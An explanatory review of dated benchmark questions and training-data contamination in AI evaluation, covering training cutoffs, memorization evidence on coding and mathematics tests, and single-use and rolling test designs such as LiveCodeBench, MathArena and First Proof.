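# Time-stamped evaluation data for measuring change in AI models' abilities

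## What dated test questions are and what they are meant to show

A dated question is a test question for an AI model where the question, its source or its answer is known to have first become available on a certain date. Researchers take such questions from programming contests, news articles, scientific papers and events that have yet to happen. They compare the date with when the model's developer stopped gathering training data. If the question is newer, a right answer is better evidence of ability, because the model is less likely to be repeating something from its training. A steady supply of new questions also lets researchers track how ability changes from one model to the next.

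Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark makers usually publish their questions so that others can check the results, but this also adds them to the web text that developers collect. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or their source material in a model's training data, and it can be unintentional. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer who removes the original may still train on a copy. Many benchmarks also start from old material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean,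 Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

### High scores from memory

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of contamination from a test of four base models, which have had general training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with their answers, although none of them was in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

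The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last among the four. The corrected scores are probably too low, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Judging by GSM8K alone, its real ability at school mathematics could be almost anywhere between 17 and 91.

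Finding a question in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect using 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that no one could work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so each task was tested with and without exposure. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and it still helped when Singh reworded the tasks. These gains are modest given that each fact appeared 64 times in the training set, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a real benchmark because they come from artificial tasks and a short period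 of extra training.

Benchmark makers have tried several ways of keeping their questions out of training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods and notes a weakness in each. A canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file as test material, works only if developers look for it and leave the marked files out of training. Encryption fails once somebody leaks the key. Hiding the answers makes everyone depend on a single evaluator. Dating the questions requires less of the developer, who only has to state honestly when data collection stopped.

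### The inference from dates

A model's training cutoff is the latest date covered by its main training data, according to its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Some models have two published dates. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic listed training data up to July 2025 but a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anyone trying to rule out the possibility that a model is recalling answers from its training data needs to use the later date.

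A model cannot have memorized an answer that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. A right answer to a newer question must therefore have come from somewhere else, and evaluators hope the model worked it out. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a programming test, *LiveCodeBench*, on this reasoning. They label each problem with the date of the contest it came from and score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. They claim only that the model was not trained on "the exact problem".

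Four assumptions stand behind the inference, and each can fail.

The first assumption is that the model's training cutoff is known. Outsiders usually have to rely on the date the developer gives, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists many models for which that date, the model's answer when asked, and a measured estimate disagree.

Later training must also have added nothing newer. After the main training, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant, which is called post-training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a stated cutoff may cover only the main training, and that data on users' preferences, gathered later, can bring in more recent facts. Anthropic (2026) describes "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says that the training data may include users' feedback, bug reports and text from other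 models. Newer test questions could have entered the training data this way, though none of this shows that they did. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the strict upper limit on how recent a model's knowledge can be, provided that nobody adds newer facts to the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation.

The inference also fails if the model can look up the answer. Many current models search the web while they work, and their training cutoff doesn't limit what they find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In a sample of 100 questions from the exam-based benchmark MedQA, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. The researchers estimate that such finds raise scores by up to 4%. That is a small amount, but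 search had little room to improve scores on some of these tests. One agent scored 89.00% on MedQA with search off and 91.28% with it on. Models can find answers to new questions just as easily, since solutions to contest problems are often online within days.

Finally, the question must not be a near copy of an old one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, all of which is public, for such copies. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, even if the wording was different. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In a separate experiment,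 the team added artificial duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test to a model's training data, at about the rate they occur naturally. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. This is the most awkward of the four assumptions for dated questions, because a problem written last week may be equivalent to one that is ten years old.

### Which kinds of contamination a date can rule out

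*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. In four of its five types, the information reaches the model through training. The fifth type, "acquired" contamination, covers answers that a model finds during the test, as in the web searches above. The table gives an example of each training type, with the date that would rule it out.

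| Type | What the training data contains | Example | What must be later than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | A web crawl picks up a public benchmark along with its answers | The first appearance of the question |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | A private genetics test draws on case reports that are already on the web | The publication of the source |
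| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks about | The task is to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, but the training data includes the discovery | The moment the outcome became known |
| Distributional | Many questions built to the same pattern | A model solves new word problems of a familiar kind but fails when someone changes the names and numbers | No date is enough |

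One question can therefore need three dates. If somebody writes a question in November 2026 about a case report from 2019, a model may answer it correctly because the report was in its training data. Even direct contamination can be hard to exclude, because contest organisers sometimes reuse problems that first appeared before the contest date. Checking dates cannot rule out distributional contamination, because a new question may follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues suggest testing for it by changing details that should not matter, such as names, and checking whether the score stays the same.

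Published scores seldom come with enough information to judge any of this. Angulo and colleagues had 38 documents coded, including developers' reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 8% gave a full account of temporal contamination, and none dealt with all five types. They recommend letting evaluators enter "unknown" for a type, which is often the honest answer for a closed model whose cutoff can't be verified.

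### Where new questions come from

New problems from programming and mathematics contests are the simplest source of dated test questions. They appear on a regular schedule, with a public date and usually a checked answer. Jain and colleagues collected 511 from three programming sites, covering May 2023 to May 2024. Thousands of contestants had already attempted these problems, which tends to expose errors. Their weakness is that they resemble older problems, because contests reuse the same techniques year after year.

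New documents allow more varied questions. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) insert spelling mistakes into the abstracts of recent scientific papers and ask models to correct them. They also shuffle the sentences in plot summaries of new films and ask models to put them back in order. Because the text is new but the tasks are familiar, a good score shows that a model can apply a skill to text it has not seen, but not that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

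Questions about future events give the strongest protection against a model answering from memory. If a researcher asks in December whether a bill will pass by March, the answer is not yet in the training data or on the web. Paleka and colleagues call it the "gold standard" to ask a forecaster unresolved questions, wait for the outcomes and then score the predictions. The drawback is the wait, which can last months or years. Forecasting also draws on judgment under uncertainty, so its results provide little direct evidence about other abilities, such as programming.

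Tests also differ in how long they keep their questions. A fixed test such as HumanEval keeps the same ones indefinitely, which makes scores from different years easy to compare but gives the questions more time to leak. Researchers give a single-use test once, before or just after its questions are published, and do not rely on it again. A new mathematics competition paper works well as a single-use test for a few days. A rolling test regularly replaces or adds questions using new material. For LiveBench, a rolling test, White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would turn over in roughly six months, and to hold back the newest questions for a month before publishing them.

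Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a constantly updated benchmark as a shifting target that makes progress over time harder to track. If the questions and the models both change, either or both could have caused a change in the score.

### Three kinds of drift

People use the word "drift" for several of these causes. Release-to-release change is a difference in ability between successive models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Served-model drift is a change in the behaviour of a model offered under an unchanged name, perhaps because the company has altered the standing instructions or the software that runs the model. Question-pool drift is a change in the difficulty or mix of the questions, and it can be deliberate. White and colleagues replace the oldest and the easiest LiveBench tasks first, so the test tends to get harder and an unchanged model should tend to score lower.

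Suppose a rolling test has 200 questions. In March a developer's chatbot answers 140 correctly, or 70%. By September the organisers have replaced 50 of the questions, and the chatbot now answers 130 correctly, or 65%. The developer may have switched to a model that is worse at these tasks, or kept the same model and changed the instructions that go with it. The chatbot may also be exactly as good as before. If it got 40 of the 50 removed questions right and only 30 of their harder replacements, that accounts for the whole fall. Luck could also contribute, since a score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points.

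The 150 questions that stayed in the test help narrow down the cause. If the chatbot answered 100 of them correctly both times, the new questions are the likely cause, but if it now gets only 92, the chatbot itself may have gotten worse. Shared questions like these are one basis for linking, which means putting scores from different sets of questions on one scale. By September, however, they have been public for months, and a newer model may have trained on them, which could raise its score on the old questions and hide a real decline.

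Researchers need to know exactly which version they tested, because shared questions cannot distinguish a new release from a change to the existing one. According to its 2025 documentation, Anthropic offers dated versions that do not change and shorter names that switch to the newest version, typically within a week of its release. A researcher who used one of the shorter names in March and again in September could have tested two different models without noticing.

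## Scores on code problems from before and after the training cutoff

Once researchers have fixed the exact version of a model, they can measure its post-cutoff drop, which is its score on questions from before its training cutoff minus its score on questions from after it. A drop can occur because the model remembers the older questions or because the newer ones are harder. Much of the evidence comes from programming contests.

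### How LiveCodeBench collects and grades problems

Jain and colleagues wrote software that copies problems from LeetCode, which is known for job-interview questions, and from the contest sites AtCoder and Codeforces. Of the 511 problems in the 2024 version, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only nine from Codeforces, whose problems were too hard to show differences between the models of the time. The team left out problems that had images or more than one correct answer. It also used the sites' own ratings to exclude problems above a set difficulty, and sorted the rest into easy, medium and hard.

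In the main task, a model reads a problem and writes a program to solve it. The grader runs the program on hidden tests, which are inputs with known outputs that the model has not seen. The program must pass all the tests for a problem, about 17 of them. AtCoder makes its tests available, but LeetCode does not, so the team used GPT-4-Turbo to write small programs that generate test inputs, and added some inputs on which human contestants' programs had failed. Each model gets ten attempts at each problem, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed.

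Each problem carries its contest date, so an evaluator can choose a time window. The testing toolkit EvalScope, for example, lets users set start and end dates and excludes problems outside that range. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator starts the window after the later of their training cutoffs. For their main comparisons, Jain and colleagues used a window starting in September 2023, which left 349 problems.

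### The original before-and-after results

The first results, from 2024, differed a great deal between models.

| Model | Relevant date | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Base-33B | Released September 2023 | From about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September |
| GPT-4o | Cutoff November 2023 | Clear fall on LeetCode problems from November onward |
| Codestral | Fall dated to the end of January 2024 | From 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones |
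| GPT-4-Turbo | Cutoff April 2023 | No marked change |
| Claude 3 | Cutoff August 2023 | No marked change in the 2024 version of the study; a fall in the 2025 version |

DeepSeek's fall is too large to be luck, even though LeetCode supplied only about 20 problems a month. But the full size of the fall is probably misleading. The model averaged about 16% across all three sites on problems from September onward, so September seems to have been an unusually bad month.

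Two comparisons suggest that memorization caused much of this fall. GPT-4-Turbo, whose cutoff came before the oldest problem in the set, scored fairly evenly over the same months. If LeetCode problems had suddenly become much harder, its scores should have fallen. The models that fell on LeetCode also stayed fairly level on AtCoder. This is consistent with memorization if their training data contained more solutions to LeetCode problems than to AtCoder problems, but Jain and colleagues did not have the data to check.

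The result for Claude 3 is harder to interpret. The 2025 version of Jain and colleagues' study, with 612 problems up to August 2024, adds Claude 3 to the models with a stark drop. It dates the drop to April 2024 in one place and April 2023 in another, but the second date must be a mistake because the problems only begin in May 2023. April 2024 is eight months after the model's stated cutoff and a month after its release. Either Anthropic trained the model on newer material than the cutoff implies, or something other than memory lowered the score. Chance could also have contributed, since each point on the graph covers two months and about 40 LeetCode problems, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about eight percentage points.

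### An old problem set and new models

LiveCodeBench grew quickly at first, from 400 problems in the initial release by Jain and colleagues, covering problems up to March 2024, to 1,055 in the sixth release, covering problems up to April 2025. The sixth was still the latest public release on 10 July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

The best models now score near the maximum on the test by Jain and colleagues. In results last updated on 1 September 2026 by Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.78% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.48%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer separate them well.

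Claude Fable 5.1 has a training cutoff of June 2026, 14 months after the newest problem in LiveCodeBench's sixth release. The release therefore contains no problems from after the model's cutoff, and LiveCodeBench has become a fixed test for the newest models. Their high scores may well reflect real skill, but evaluators can no longer use problem dates to rule out memorization.

### The earlier study by Roberts and colleagues

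People began to doubt contest scores soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The programmer Horace He reported that it had solved all ten of the easiest Codeforces problems he cited from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, looked for the same gap in about 8,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and more than 800 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a stated training cutoff of September 2021, so both collections included problems from before and after it.

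The researchers also looked for a more specific sign of memory than the drop in scores. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. A model that remembers solutions should do better on problems with many copies in its training data, but a problem's popularity should not help the model if the problem came out after its cutoff.

The researchers ran each program on the public tests shown with the problem as well as on the hidden ones. The statistical model treats each test as a trial that the program can pass or fail. If *p* is the chance of passing a test, then

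log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × difficulty + *c* × log(GitHub mentions)

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of passing. The researchers estimated *a*, *b* and *c* separately for problems from before and after the cutoff. Memory should make *c* positive before the cutoff and close to zero after it.

Roberts and colleagues found that for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub mentions went with a 4.5% rise in the odds of passing (95% interval 3.9% to 5.1%). For problems from after the cutoff, the estimate was 0.0% (−1.4% to 1.4%). The pre-cutoff effect is statistically clear but small. If a program passed 20% of tests, a one-unit rise would take it to about 20.7%. The intervals are probably too narrow, since some problems have hundreds of tests and a program based on one wrong idea may fail most of them together.

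The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo was weaker. Its estimate fell from 2.5% before the cutoff to 1.4% after it, and the intervals overlap. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), the first version of the study, concluded that both models had probably seen the problems. In their 2024 presentation, Roberts and colleagues drew that conclusion about Codeforces only for GPT-4.

On the stricter Project Euler test, the models had to give the final number without writing any code, even though finding it can take a computer a long calculation. GPT-4 got some of the older problems right, and its odds of success rose by 47.8% with each unit of GitHub presence. Neither model solved any of the 72 or so newer problems. The correct answers point to memorization, because it is hard to see how else a model could have produced them.

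Roberts and colleagues also checked whether the problems had changed. They found no statistically significant change in difficulty ratings or topics after the cutoff. That does not prove the problems were equivalent, and other figures from the study suggest they were not. For example, the typical input in Codeforces' public tests grew from 18 characters to 38. In the presentation, the researchers accepted that the problems had shifted in many ways that are hard to separate, but argued that the effect for GPT-4 was too large for these shifts alone to explain.

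### Separating memory from difficulty

A second model can help to show how much of a drop comes from harder problems. Suppose an older model solves 50% of problems from before its cutoff and 40% of those from after it. A newer model, trained after both periods, solves 58% and 54% of the same two sets. Both sets could be in the newer model's training data, so memory should help it about equally with each. The researcher therefore puts its four-point fall down to harder problems and takes that away from the older model's fall:

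(50 − 40) − (58 − 54) = 6 points

The remaining six points are an estimate of how much memorization raised the older model's score on the earlier problems. Using the full ten-point drop after the cutoff would have overstated this effect.

This subtraction assumes that the harder problems lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. That is reasonable when the scores are fairly close, as they are here, but it is unreliable near the top of the scale. Suppose the newer model had gone from 95% to 93%. Its odds of success would have fallen by about 30%, and the same fall in odds would take the older model from 50% to about 41%. Harder problems would then explain two points of the older model's ten-point drop if the effect is measured in points, but almost nine if it is measured in odds. Current models score around 90% on LiveCodeBench, so the choice of scale can determine how much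 of a drop is attributed to harder problems.

The subtraction also assumes that memory helps the newer model equally in both periods. Older problems have had more time to spread across the web, so the newer model may remember them better. Memory would then explain part of its four-point fall, and the six-point estimate would be too low. The subtraction further assumes that the older model has seen none of the later problems and that any change in topic affects both models equally. If the later contests had more geometry problems and only the older model was bad at geometry, the subtraction would count that weakness as memory.

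Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. If each period has 200 problems and the two models tend to fail on some of the same ones, the six-point estimate would have a standard error of about five points, so the true figure could easily be zero.

The result is even less certain when the older and newer material differ in kind. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compared threads from 2008 to 2018 on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange with threads from early 2026 on the technology forum Hacker News. Models did no better on the older threads, but if those threads were harder to follow, the difficulty could have hidden an advantage from memory.

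The wording of a question can affect scores. *Test of Time* reports that LiveCodeBench's post-cutoff drop in scores disappeared when the same models were retested after a language model did a simple rewrite of the questions.

If some models benefit more than others from remembering answers, the ranking of models can change. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models on 208 forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions from before and after its cutoff was more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. When the ranking included only the 94 questions whose outcomes none of the models could have seen, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 94 questions are few for ranking so many models.

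### Cutoffs that are wrong or differ by source

All of these comparisons split the problems at a cutoff date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that one date may not be enough, because a model's training data can stop at different times for different sources. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest perplexity, whose versions best match the model's knowledge, as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

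For three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the month the dataset's makers copied Wikipedia. The developers of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, as documented, but the effective cutoff was in 2019. The developers of another model, FalconRW, removed wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still best matched Wikipedia as it was around January 2020, because other websites had copied the pages.

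Cheng and colleagues traced these mismatches to two causes. A new crawl of the web contains many old pages, so a dataset collected in 2023 can hold more text from 2019 than from 2023. Developers' deduplication software also misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate.

The text of contest problems hardly changes after publication, which makes them more like news articles than Wikipedia pages. When Cheng and colleagues applied their method to *New York Times* articles, the results agreed with the stated cutoffs. But people keep posting solutions and discussions of a contest problem for years, so the training data may include problems from just before the cutoff but few of their solutions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests knowledge of recently changed facts, found that some models' scores begin to fall before the cutoff, and suggests a similar explanation, that the training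 data covers the final months thinly.

Training after the stated cutoff can expose a model to problems published after that date. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after September 2021. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have seen even more, which would explain why it still did slightly better on post-cutoff problems with more GitHub mentions.

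Both errors tend to make the post-cutoff drop too small. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher on a set of problems if it has seen all of them. If it has seen only 80% of the problems labelled "before", memory adds 8 points to its score on them. If it has also seen 20% of those labelled "after", memory adds 2 points there, and the measured drop is 6 points instead of 10. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that memory did not help.

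### No sudden fall in six newer models

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 interactive contest problems, a type that both LiveCodeBench and Roberts and colleagues had left out. In these problems, the program must discover hidden information by sending a limited number of queries to a judge. In the simplest example, it must find a particular zero in a hidden list by asking for the sums of different stretches of the list.

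The researchers looked for signs of contamination in six models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, and two Qwen3 models. For each year, they averaged each model's score over all problems from that year or later. A sudden change as the starting year moved forward would have suggested that memorized problems from a certain period were raising the score. They found only gradual changes.

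The contrast with DeepSeek's sharp drop in 2023 is of limited use because Li and colleagues used the same calendar years for every model instead of dividing the problems at each model's cutoff. They therefore did not measure a post-cutoff drop. If nearly all the problems predate the models' cutoffs, the models could have seen problems from every year. Memorization would then raise scores across all years without causing a sudden drop.

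Averaging over all later years also makes a sudden fall look gradual. If a model scores 50% in each of the first nine of ten years and 40% in the last, with the same number of problems each year, its average is 49% over all ten years, 48% over the last five, 45% over the last two and 40% over the final year alone. With 322 problems spread over many years, the final year's score would be based on few of them.

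The weakest models scored too low to show much of a fall. Qwen3-32B solved only 9.6% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 55.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The check does count against the possibility that the strongest models' scores depended heavily on problems from a few years. The team plans to add problems twice a year, which would eventually make it possible to compare these models' scores on problems from before and after their cutoffs.

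### New issues from software repositories

Contest problems are short and self-contained, but much of a programmer's work is changing large existing programs. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere introduced in 2023, tests this kind of work. A model receives the code of a real project and an issue (a bug report or feature request), and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The grader runs tests that failed before the human developers' fix and should now pass, along with others that should still pass. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a fixed set of 500 of these tasks that human programmers checked. The issues and the human fixes are all public.

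Two projects from 2025 collect newer issues automatically. One of them, SWE-rebench, from the company Nebius, searches GitHub for fixes that refer to an issue and also change the project's tests. A language model works out how to install each project, which is often the hardest step to automate. The software then runs the tests with and without the fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes a failing test pass. This produced more than 21,000 Python tasks. The public ranking uses newer tasks, gives every model the same tools and instructions, and marks results where an issue is older than the model's release.

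SWE-bench-Live, from a group led by Microsoft researchers, uses an AI agent to install each project and saves the working setup so others can run it. It began with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, based on issues opened since the start of 2024. In the launch paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 19.25% of the tasks, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent software.

That 24-point gap is much larger than most of the drops on contest problems, but it is not a post-cutoff drop, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ran until late 2024 and many of the "live" issues were older than that. The new test also covers 93 projects instead of 12, and no human programmers had removed unclear or unfair tasks. Contamination of the older test may explain part of the gap, but these differences could also explain much of it. A cleaner comparison would use issues from the same projects, screened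 the same way, from before and after a model's cutoff.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which could reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the human-written fixes or task details from memory. Faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score on the benchmark is too high or too low.

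## Mathematics problems used once, as soon as they are set

A comparison of scores on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff is only as reliable as the cutoff date. Evaluators can avoid relying on that date by using single-use tests. Mathematics offers two good sources of new problems for such tests: competitions held within the past few days, and problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

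If a developer released a model before the problems appeared and has not changed it since, evaluators don't need to know its training cutoff or what was added in post-training. They still have to stop the model from looking up the answers, and the problems may resemble old ones. An unpublished problem has no solution online, but evaluators have to trust that its author kept the solution private.

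### MathArena

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions of 2025. Four of the competitions ask only for a final answer, usually a number: AIME (a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad) and three harder contests run by universities (HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC). The US olympiad and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) ask for proofs. The models were also tested on 20 recent puzzles from Project Euler, for which they could run code.

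Each model answers each final-answer question four times, and its score is the share of correct answers. Software checks whether each answer is mathematically equal to the official one, a language model checks it again, and a person reviews any disagreement. For proofs, two human judges separately grade each solution without knowing which model wrote it. The team runs the models between a few hours and a few days after a contest. It also tests models released later, but marks them on the public ranking as possibly contaminated.

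The best results from 2025 are in this marked group. In the autumn, GPT-5 led the four final-answer contests with an average of 91.3%, followed by Grok 4 Fast with 90.6% and Grok 4 with 90.4%. The contests had taken place by May, and the three models came out between July and September. Their training data may well have ended before the contests, but ruling out memorization again means relying on the developers' dates. Models released before September 2024 could not have seen the HMMT 2025 problems, and they scored below 10% on that contest.

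Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5's average a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, which is probably too narrow because they treat the four answers to each of 130 problems as 520 independent trials. If the four answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 130 independent trials, and the interval would be plus or minus 4.9 points. The correct margin is somewhere between these two figures, so the scores are weak evidence for the order of the top three models.

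Proofs were much harder for these models. On the 2025 IMO, GPT-5 earned 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. One of the human judges looked at some rejected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. An unreleased OpenAI model earned 35 points on the same contest, a gold-medal score, according to the news site The Sociable.

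### Signs of memory in AIME 2024

For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorized problems from older contests. They compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using students' results to adjust for any change in difficulty. For example, if the top tenth of students scored at least 50% in 2024 and at least 40% in 2025, a model that scored 40% in 2025 should have scored about 50% in 2024. If it scored 65% in 2024, the extra 15 points may come from memory.

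Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps on HMMT were much smaller, perhaps because HMMT is less well known and developers' training data contains less of it.

An excess of 10 or 20 points in a single model's score is not conclusive evidence of contamination. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of up to about 13 points. Finding an excess in many models adds only limited evidence, because they all answered the same problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than students, every model would look contaminated. That would not easily explain QwQ's 40-point excess, and the contrast with HMMT also suggests memorisation.

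New contests can also contain problems similar to older ones. The team used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar problems online for eight of the 30 on AIME and one of the 30 on HMMT. These were mostly the easier problems, and the team concluded that they did not affect the overall results. But a model could have been trained on problems similar to about a quarter of the AIME set before the contest took place.

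### Proofs from before and after the cutoff

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, looked for a drop in scores on proof problems set after the models' training cutoffs. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and a proof of each problem from each of three models. Experts scored the proofs on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point on 87.5% of these.

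| Model | Stated cutoff | Problems before / after | Average before | Average after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 116 / 29 | 2.73 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 92 / 53 | 3.02 | 2.59 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 98 / 47 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 0.40 |

Only the 29 problems from 2025 came after all three cutoffs. Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the drops. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is plausible on this scale, the standard error is about 0.5 for Gemini's drop and a little over 0.4 for each of the others. Chance could then just barely explain Gemini's drop and would easily explain the other two.

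The mix of contests also changed. The models did best on the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, but the dataset has no Putnam problems from 2025, so all 36 count towards Gemini's "before" average. Without them, Gemini's drop shrinks to about 0.8.

Much of Gemini's remaining drop comes from six problems in the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini averaged 1.00 on them, compared with 3.12 on the same contest in earlier years. But o3's average rose from 3.71 to 5.17. Harder problems should have lowered both models' scores, and losing the help of memory should not have raised o3's. Excluding this contest too would reduce Gemini's drop to only about 0.45. The comparison is consistent with either some contamination in all three models or none.

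### How First Proof works

Competition problems have to be solvable by a student in a few hours. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems that came up in mathematicians' own work. It gave AI systems three batches of ten problems in 2026.

The February batch was informal. The organisers published the problems, gave anyone interested a week to try them, and then released their own solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*, the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much mathematicians had helped the AI. The Sociable reported that in the organisers' own trials, public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced confidently worded proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct.

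For the batch they graded in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They promised not to discuss the problems with AI systems, except through a service that did not store the questions, and not to work for AI companies during the project.
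2. The authors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model reduced it at once to a known result and the other because a search found a paper that nearly answered it. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
3. Each AI system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. The organisers ran the systems on their own cloud account and accepted only systems that used publicly available models.
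4. Two or three specialists reviewed each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor only if the reviewer would trust another expert to fix it without a further check.

The trial runs make near copies less likely, but they also make the test harder than a random sample of unpublished problems. If the organisers screen each new batch with the latest models, the problems will tend to get harder as the models improve.

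A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team from ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and elsewhere, passed on six problems. A harness is software that calls AI models many times to attempt a problem and check the work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered with a single prompt per problem, passed on five, as did a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. A harness from Princeton passed on one. ProofCouncil might have passed on a seventh, but errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from returning an answer to Problem 6, which both systems with five passes solved.

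### New problems with old solutions

Keeping a problem secret does not prevent AI systems from adapting a published proof of a similar result, as happened with Problem 2. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had recently published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be. For First Proof, he wrote a variant that his published theorem does not directly settle. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and kept his labels, without citing it.

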